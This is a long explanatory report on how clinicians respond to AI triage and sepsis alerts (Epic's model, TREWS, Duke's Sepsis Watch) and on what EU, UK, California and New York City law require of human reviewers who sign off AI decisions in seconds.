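In the first few weeks, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. A senior manager said that this convinced the nurses to trust the tool. But one dramatic case doesn't show how often the tool is right, and it could lead staff to accept suggestions they should question. Staff would learn more from a monthly list of disagreements, including those where the nurse was right.

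### Seconds available and seconds needed

Triage nurses have three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. They spend most of that time asking questions, measuring vital signs and typing. The AI needs the patient's answers and measurements, so its advice arrives near the end, when the nurse has probably formed a view and the next patient is waiting.

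Suppose the explanation is 60 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, it takes 15 seconds to read, plus perhaps five to compare with the patient. A nurse who spends four minutes on each patient sees 15 an hour:

15 × 20 seconds = 5 minutes

Reading every explanation would therefore take up time each hour in which the nurse could have triaged more than one patient. If the nurse read only when they disagreed with the suggested level, and they disagreed 15% of the time, reading would take 45 seconds an hour. But they would miss cases in which they and the AI agreed on the wrong level. They would also need to choose a level before looking at the AI's, or they might never notice that they disagreed.

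Shorter explanations can be worth reading every time if they contain something the nurse does not know. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* notes that triage nurses do not always have time to review a patient's records. The UMass manager gave the example of a patient with a fever who does not mention having sickle cell disease, which makes a fever much more dangerous. The words "history of sickle cell disease" take a second or two to read and could change the nurse's decision. A list of the vital signs the nurse has just typed in would take longer to read and add almost nothing, unless it exposed a typing error.

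Dispatchers have even less time. In the Copenhagen trial, the average dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest without help 20 seconds after the alert. The dispatcher would have spent 15 of those seconds reading a 60-word explanation while also listening to the caller. A few words from the call, such as "caller says he is gasping", might have been quick enough to read and still useful, because dispatchers can easily mistake gasping for normal breathing. The trial did not test this, since its alerts gave no reasons.

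## Sepsis alerts: three hospital systems compared

Staff at Yale New Haven Health received more than 140,000 sepsis alerts in the first ten months of 2023, or roughly 460 a day, and acknowledged 13% of them. Copenhagen's dispatchers, by comparison, received only about five cardiac-arrest alerts a day. Yale's alerts came from a model made by Epic Systems, whose health-record software more than half of US hospitals use. A Yale nurse practitioner gave the Yale figures at a webinar, according to the *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) by AgileMD, which sells a competing product. At five hospitals with TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, staff evaluated 89% of the alerts. Duke University Hospital had nurses watch the screen and telephone the emergency doctors.

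Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment raises mortality by 4%.

The early signs of sepsis, such as a fast pulse or a fever, have many other causes, and a nurse with several patients may not notice a pattern forming. Hospitals therefore use software to rank patients by predicted risk, so staff can examine the most likely cases first. US health agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis care, which gives managers another reason to install the software.

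### Epic's model in Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and an alert can appear when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, with a threshold of 6, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their counts give this table:

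| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Singh's team also found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scores the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported 76–83%. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded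 scores recorded after staff had intervened.

The burden is much heavier if staff respond to every alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that they would have to make 109 evaluations to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next four hours. (It also gives a figure of 15 for one alert per patient, which doesn't fit the counts above. Singh's own figure is eight.)

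Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even at that threshold, and a higher one would have missed more. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

### Why staff stop responding

Most of Michigan's false alarms, like Copenhagen's, arose because the condition is uncommon. The model wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, but patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to 1. Even if the model had caught all 2,552 cases, with the same number of false alarms, 71% of the patients it flagged would not have had sepsis.

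Many of the correct alerts were also redundant. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The other 660 got them without any need for the alert. An alert therefore pointed to a patient whose treatment was late about once in 38 times:

6,971 ÷ 183 ≈ 38

Suppose that checking a patient takes five minutes.

| What staff want to find | Checks per case | Time per case |
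|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at any point in the stay | 8 | 40 minutes |
| Sepsis without timely antibiotics | 38 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Sepsis in the next four hours, answering every alert | 109 | 9 hours 5 minutes |

A nurse who checked 26 flagged patients, which would take 13 shifts at two checks per shift, would have an even chance of finding one whose antibiotics were late. Each check takes five minutes from other patients, and skipping one usually has no visible consequence. The nurse learns from experience that the next alert is probably not worth opening.

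This habit is hard to reverse, because someone who no longer opens alerts will not notice if the alerts become more accurate. It also causes staff to miss correct alerts. If Michigan's staff had responded to 13% of alerts, as Yale's did, and chosen them at random, they would have reached about 24 of the 183 patients whose treatment was late.

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising its alert threshold, but it will miss more cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier screening process produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For the replacement, the researchers chose a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue and accepted a sensitivity of 76% instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

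The number of alerts can also jump without any change to the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts from Epic's model rose by 43%, partly because the remaining patients were sicker. Michigan's nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

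### When no action is the right response

A low response rate doesn't always mean that staff ignored the alert. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the new screens that Ochsner Health, in Louisiana, built around Epic's model. Only patients at high or very high risk triggered an alert. The nurse saw the abnormal results and answered three questions about infection, symptoms and organ damage. A doctor who disagreed could silence the alert for at least 24 hours by choosing a reason.

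Between March and September 2022, the share of alerts that led to a recorded action rose from 8.7% to 12.2%. Ochsner was adding hospitals at the same time, so the new screens may not have caused the whole increase.

Nurses answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients. Staff started the sepsis protocol for 39 of them, but another 182 were already receiving appropriate treatment. If only the 39 counted as successes, those 182 would count as failures of oversight, although a nurse had looked at the evidence and found nothing more to do.

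### What Epic changed

A later Michigan evaluation of 77,000 patients examined whether the model warned staff early enough to help. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such a model can draw on tests and treatments that clinicians order because they already suspect sepsis. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance, before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

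The old version also did poorly in two county emergency departments in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window.

Epic had released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, which learns from a clinical definition of sepsis and which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows the range across the four, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of cases:

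| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (50% is chance) | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version also performed well, with a ranking accuracy of 80–90%, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis). In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis, depending on the health system.

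The 60% sensitivity figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when the model is unreliable unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the model flagged about 42% of the total (0.60 × 0.70). No alert could have given much warning of sepsis that was already present in the first hour, but staff should not take a missing alert as reassurance.

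False alarms remain common. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total substantially but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as in 2021, although the new version caught a much larger share of cases. A nurse there who had learned to ignore the old alerts might see little reason to start opening the new ones, though the study did not measure how staff responded.

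As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### TREWS: confirm, dismiss or wait

TREWS stands for Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe how it worked at a 285-bed community hospital:

1. TREWS calculated each patient's risk from the health record. It waited for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, so that a doctor could verify the problem.
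2. The doctor opened the TREWS page inside the patient's record. It listed the measurements that the model had used, with a star beside the most important.
3. The doctor confirmed sepsis, dismissed the alert, or paused it until more information was available.
4. If the doctor confirmed sepsis, they could order treatment from the same page, which nurses could also see.

The stars were a simple form of feature attribution. The software chose them by replacing each measurement with the population average and recalculating the risk. It starred the measurements whose replacement changed the risk most.

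Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits at five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts. Staff evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% in total. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they weren't simply agreeing with the software. Henry and colleagues report that most comparable systems either get responses to only 6–45% of their alerts or need dedicated staff.

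Doctors opened the alerts but paid little attention to the explanation. In interviews with 20 doctors and nurses, Henry and colleagues found that most did not know how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They had little time to explore the starred measurements and did not expect the model's reasoning to change their decisions. They trusted TREWS because they had seen it work, or because a colleague or department head had recommended it. They could also check an alert by examining the patient, without relying on the explanation.

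The hospital had worked hard to win staff over. The TREWS team attended staff meetings, adjusted the alerts based on feedback and added a button for questions. The hospital also switched off its old sepsis pop-up, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

### Does confirming an alert quickly save lives?

In a 2022 companion study of patients with sepsis, mortality was 18.7% lower among those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts nobody evaluated in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

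The researchers did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow confirmation, although Mirugwe calls this study a trial. An alert may go unanswered because the team is overwhelmed, and its patients may be more likely to die whatever happens to the alert.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on calm shifts, where 10% die, and 1,000 on overloaded shifts, where 15% die. Suppose also that staff confirm 80% of alerts quickly on calm shifts and 40% on overloaded ones, and that quick confirmation does not affect survival.

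| | Calm shifts | Overloaded shifts | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick confirmation | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 400 patients, 60 deaths | 11.7% |
| Slow or none | 200 patients, 20 deaths | 600 patients, 90 deaths | 13.8% |

In this example, mortality is 15% lower with quick confirmation, although confirming quickly saved nobody. The researchers tried to control for such differences, so the real bias is probably smaller, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. A hospital could get firmer evidence by randomly showing alerts for some patients and suppressing them for others, as in the Copenhagen trial, though doctors might object to withholding a sepsis warning.

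*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death after emergency departments introduced a sepsis alert. This too is an association, and hospitals often improve their sepsis care in other ways when they install an alert.

### Sepsis Watch: a nurse who telephones

Duke's Sepsis Watch gave the screen to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who monitored the emergency department remotely, instead of to the doctors treating the patient. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. The interviews began four months after the system's launch.

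The model estimated the chance that a patient would develop sepsis in the next four hours. The designers did not show the exact number. Each patient appeared on a coloured card instead:

- black for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis,
- red for high risk,
- orange for medium risk, and
- yellow for low risk.

For a black or red card, the nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse checked that staff ordered and completed the treatment.

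Doctors said they often ignored pop-ups, but a call got their attention immediately. The nurses learned to discuss several patients in one call, avoid calling during shift changes and mention details from the chart to show that they had read it. They also acted as a filter, since a doctor heard about a patient only after a nurse had looked at the case.

The phone calls still interrupted doctors and did not always give them new information. One doctor complained of getting a call an hour after ordering any blood culture. The doctor already suspected infection, and the model seemed to be picking up that suspicion, much as Epic's first version did. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call if doctors had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

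Nurses also sometimes delayed calling about a patient with little information in the chart. They felt uncomfortable calling without more, and the wait used up part of the model's early warning. They couldn't explain a red card when a doctor asked, because the system gave no reasons, and they couldn't insist on treatment. One nurse would not argue with a doctor who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was only "looking at a computer screen".

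All this took staff time that a pop-up does not require. Sandhu and colleagues do not report the hours, but keeping one nurse at a screen around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. The nurses must be experienced enough to judge a chart and confident enough to call a senior doctor they may never have met. Some enjoyed the work and were proud of their new role. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop the programme, so the interviews may make it look better than it was.

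HIMSS's *Sepsis case study* (2024) describes a similar pilot at two hospitals in another US health system, where a dedicated "virtual nurse" checks a list of high-risk patients and assesses each alert. The health system's sepsis deaths, relative to the number expected, fell by 28% over two years. The improvement occurred at 24 of its 28 sites, so the two-hospital pilot can't account for it.

### Accuracy, workflow or a named person

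The reported response rates measure different things. Yale's 13% is a share of alerts, and one patient can trigger many. If a patient triggers ten alerts and a nurse responds once, the response rate is 10% by alert and 100% by patient. AgileMD claims that Yale did much better after switching to AgileMD's product, but the figure it gives for that product, over 90%, is a share of patients and can't be compared directly with the 13%.

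The accuracy figures are also hard to compare because the studies measured them differently. Michigan's researchers applied a fixed definition of sepsis to every patient's record, and 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's model met it. The 38% for TREWS comes from the alerts that staff evaluated. TREWS was probably more accurate than Epic's first version, but these numbers do not show by how much.

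Accuracy alone does not get staff to respond to an alert. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier alert in Duke's hospitals that warned when patients were getting worse for any reason. The score behind the alert performed well, but nurses ignored the alert 86% of the time. They did not know how to use the score, and the alert kept returning for the same patient after they had declined it. Duke University Hospital replaced it with a colour-coded score that appears only around shift changes, for the nurses in charge of each ward. It is unclear how much this raised the response rate.

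Fitting an alert into the clinical workflow seems to matter more than explaining it better. TREWS gave doctors a quick way to disagree or wait, and let them order treatment on the same page. Sepsis Watch had a nurse choose when to ask the doctor a direct question. Neither system depended on anyone studying explanations of the model's output. Ochsner's redesign, which used Epic's model, also gave staff clear options, but the share of alerts leading to action stayed low. Good design may therefore not make up for frequent false or redundant alerts.

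Assigning someone to watch the screen is the most direct remedy for unopened alerts, because the task no longer competes with caring for other patients. It does less to ensure that doctors act on the alerts. At Duke, the doctor still had to believe the nurse, who had no authority to overrule a doctor who declined to act.

Comparing these hospitals cannot show how much each feature contributed. The TREWS hospitals had a different model, screen and patients from Yale's, and a development team on hand to answer questions. Epic's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, so clinicians' trust in the same software could vary between hospitals. Mirugwe thinks that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason for TREWS's success, but accepts that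 the contrast with Epic has no single cause.

A hospital could separate some of these causes by using the same model on every ward and randomly assigning each ward to receive alerts as pop-ups or through a nurse. If doctors on the wards with a nurse treated more sepsis cases early, the model's accuracy could not explain the difference. The hospital would also need to record the nurses' hours, since the same staff might have found as many cases by visiting more patients.

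## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Duke's nurses read a patient's chart before they phoned a doctor about a sepsis warning. Suppose instead that a reviewer has the power to overrule the AI, spends five seconds on each case and never opens the explanation. At that pace, the reviewer could sign off 5,760 cases in an eight-hour day. Whether this is legal depends on the place, the kind of decision and what else the organisation does:

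| Law | Five-second review in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Oversight duties do not apply yet; arguable from 2 December 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Probably an automated decision, which needs a legal exception and safeguards |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Probably an automated decision, but usually lawful with safeguards |
| California's SB 1120 | Unlawful for refusing care as medically unnecessary |
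| New York City's Local Law 144 | Lawful if the employer has had the software audited and has notified applicants |

### What the AI Act requires of the interface

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and ranking emergency patients. The list does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims, so a European version of Cigna's PxDx might fall outside it.

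Article 14 applies to the product. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, the company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
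- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system, and
- stop the system safely.

These are all things the reviewer must be *able* to do. A supplier can meet the requirement with a clear explanation and a working override button, even if the reviewer never uses either.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. An organisation generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no similar requirement to check each rejected job or loan application.

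### What it requires of the employer, bank or hospital

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the organisation that uses the system. These include following the supplier's instructions, monitoring the system, keeping its automatic logs for at least six months, and telling people that the organisation is using it to help make decisions about them. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

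A reviewer who spends five seconds on each case has authority but may not have the necessary support. If a quota forces that pace, a regulator could reasonably say that the reviewer lacks support. But the article sets no minimum time and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. Its wording would be harder to apply to a reviewer who has plenty of time and chooses not to use it.

The breach could be much clearer if the supplier's instructions tell reviewers to read the explanation before refusing anyone, because an organisation that lets its staff skip it is not following the instructions. A regulator would therefore want to see the instructions, the staffing plan and the training records as well as the logs. The logs may not show whether anyone opened an explanation, since Article 26 does not say that they must record this.

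### Why these duties do not apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review notes that medical devices are in the second group, so the later date may well apply to a hospital's sepsis model.

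The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time, because the amendments leave the requirements for high-risk systems largely unchanged.

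Some systems may never come under the rules. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that installed a credit model in November 2027 could therefore continue indefinitely with reviewers who spend five seconds on each decision. Banks regularly refit such models to new data, so much will depend on whether refitting counts as a significant design change.

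Organisations must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. An employer that has given its reviewers no training or guidance could be in breach today.

### When a human decision counts as automated

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can count as such a decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.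 The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data such as health records.

Whether Article 22 applies to a decision that a person reviewed for five seconds depends on whether the decision was still based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection regulators said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Our five-second reviewer has the authority and competence, but almost certainly doesn't consider all the relevant data unless the cases are so simple that it fits on one screen. The guidelines don't bind courts, so the organisation could still argue that the review was enough, but it would have the weaker case.

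In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Schufa, the German credit bureau, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. Schufa argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons for disagreeing. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Schufa's reading would leave a gap in legal protection because the law would treat the score as mere preparation.

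This test measures how much the score influences the result, not how carefully anyone reads the file. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low scores, and a conscientious loan officer spends an hour on each case and refuses 990 of them. The score probably still counts as a decision. If a careless officer instead approved 300 of them at random, the same score would look much less decisive.

It is less certain that the ruling covers a bank that runs its own model. The court was worried about a gap in protection when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. The gap is smaller when a bank does both, because the bank holds the model and the file, and the applicant can demand information and a human review from it. Still, it would be odd if a lender could avoid Article 22 by producing the same score itself. The regulators' "token gesture" test applies in either case.

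Even if Article 22 applies, the five-second review is not automatically illegal. A bank could accept that its decisions are automated, show that it needs automation to enter into the contract, and offer a proper review to anyone who asks. Its legal position is much weaker if it tells applicants that a person decided and denies them the safeguards on that basis.

The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states settled their negotiating position in October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but talks cannot start until the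 Parliament has agreed its own. The existing text applies until the talks finish.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

A person who is subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor risk. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, summarises the ruling:

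- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
- If the company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two interests.

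The words "actually applied" matter in cases like that of the German bank, where loan consultants hid the tool's reasons and talked about inflation instead. In the Austrian case, the customer's real profile may not have matched the result the company reported to her. The court held that the explanation must cover such a discrepancy, according to Mondaq. A bank that answers a customer's formal request with a reason a consultant invented has not explained the procedure it applied.

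The right to an explanation belongs to the applicant, so it does not oblige the reviewer to read anything. A bank could give a good explanation to every customer who asks while its own staff never open one. The right also applies only when the decision is automated, so an organisation that insists the decision was made by a reviewer who spent five seconds on the case is also arguing that it owes the applicant no explanation of this kind.

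### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not say how long a review must take or require the reviewer to read an explanation, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

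A reviewer who spends five seconds agreeing with a credit or hiring score would probably not count as meaningfully involved, because the score is a product of profiling and the reviewer adds nothing to it. The case is less clear if the reviewer has already met the applicant. The Zhejiang loan officers interviewed every borrower for half an hour, so an officer who then took five seconds to confirm the AI's recommendation might still have been meaningfully involved.

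Failing the test has milder consequences for a British organisation than for one in the EU. The new law generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which would include most medical triage. A lender whose decisions don't use sensitive data could therefore comply by providing these safeguards, even if it admitted that its reviewers were a formality.

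### California: a doctor must consider the patient's record

California's SB 1120 comes closest to banning the five-second review outright. Since January 2025, it has applied to state-regulated health plans and insurers. It covers AI, algorithms and "other software", so a simple list of codes like Cigna's would not be exempt just because it isn't AI. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

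A doctor cannot do the review the law requires in five seconds, even for a patient with a short medical record, because five seconds is enough to read only 20 words at 240 words a minute. The doctor must consider the information the law lists, so having the power to overrule the software is not enough. This goes further than Medicare's WISeR rule, which requires a clinician to review a refusal but does not list what the clinician has to look at.

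However, a doctor does not breach SB 1120 just by leaving the AI's explanation closed. SB 1120 requires the doctor to read the patient's notes, and studying a feature attribution, for however long, does not meet that requirement. To prove a breach, a regulator would need records of when the doctor opened the notes, and would have to rule out that the doctor had read them some other way, such as on paper or during an earlier review.

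The law also allows software to approve care without a doctor, and to refuse a claim for reasons other than medical necessity, such as a lapsed policy. State insurance law generally does not apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, even if an insurer administers the plan. The federal court in the PxDx case relied on an older California rule, so SB 1120 has not yet been tested in a comparable case.

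### New York City: the weaker the review, the more the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, does not require anyone to review the recommendations that hiring software makes. It requires an independent audit of the software for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the year before use. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the software.

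The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, and the human reviewer's role matters only for deciding whether it does. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgement. If a recruiter spends five seconds following the score, the law covers the tool, but the recruiter can keep working this way if the employer has done the audit and sent the notices.

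An employer that wants to avoid the audit therefore has a reason to claim that its recruiters weigh the score against everything else. Applicants can't see whether this is true. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't cover them.

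The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Even if only half of those were real breaches, the department missed most of them.

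### Proving that a review was a formality

A log showing that a reviewer spent five seconds on each case is strong but not conclusive evidence that the review was inadequate. Investigators would also need to know what else the reviewer saw, how many cases they had to finish, and what happened to colleagues who took longer.

The burden of producing this evidence falls on different parties under different laws. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a bank with no record of what its reviewers do is in a weak position. In a US lawsuit against an insurer, the patient usually has to obtain the insurer's records and use them to prove the case.

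An authority could test more directly whether a reviewer notices errors by placing wrong recommendations in the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer corrected three out of 100, the true correction rate would very likely be below 9%. None of the provisions discussed here requires such a test, so an organisation can comply with a duty to provide oversight without knowing whether its reviewers notice errors.

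### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS paper on human oversight lists 12 assumptions that it considers overly optimistic. It says it is not interpreting the law, but most of them bear on whether the legal duties can work:

| About | The mistaken assumption |
|---|---|
| The technology | The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for |
| | It will hand unusual cases to a person |
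| People working with it | Automation does not influence human judgement |
| | A decision is not automated if a human supervises it |
| | Reviewers have the authority to decide |
| | People and machines do better together |
| | Reviewers have suitable tools for overriding |
| | Transparency and explanations improve oversight |
| | Oversight can make up for a faulty system |
| The reviewers | They know what to do |
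| | They are able to do it |
| | Their intentions fit the role |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses Durham police in England to illustrate the assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. Officers there had the final say on whether to keep a suspect in custody or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, organisations should presume that the system is deciding by itself and design the oversight accordingly. A bank that adopted this presumption could not count reviewers who spend five seconds on a decision as a safeguard.

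The paper also cites an experiment with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. Making our reviewer open the explanation might therefore make some decisions worse, especially if the explanation takes only five seconds to read.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent demands for repayment. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded volume, and many staff passed notices on without a proper review. A rule that only gave staff the power to overrule the system would not have changed this, since they already had that power in theory.

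### Do oversight rules protect faulty systems?

Ben Green, a US researcher on algorithms and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green gives two reasons. First, the evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and seldom judge well which is which. Second, the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a system it could not defend on its merits by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

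Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. An arrangement like our five-second reviewer would probably fail the evidence requirement, but it might satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

The first step does not hold for all reviewers. The Zhejiang loan officers' decisions had a slightly higher estimated profit than the AI's, and the doctors using TREWS rejected many of its sepsis alerts. Both groups had information of their own, from an interview or an examination. Green's evidence applies best to reviewers who see only what the software shows.

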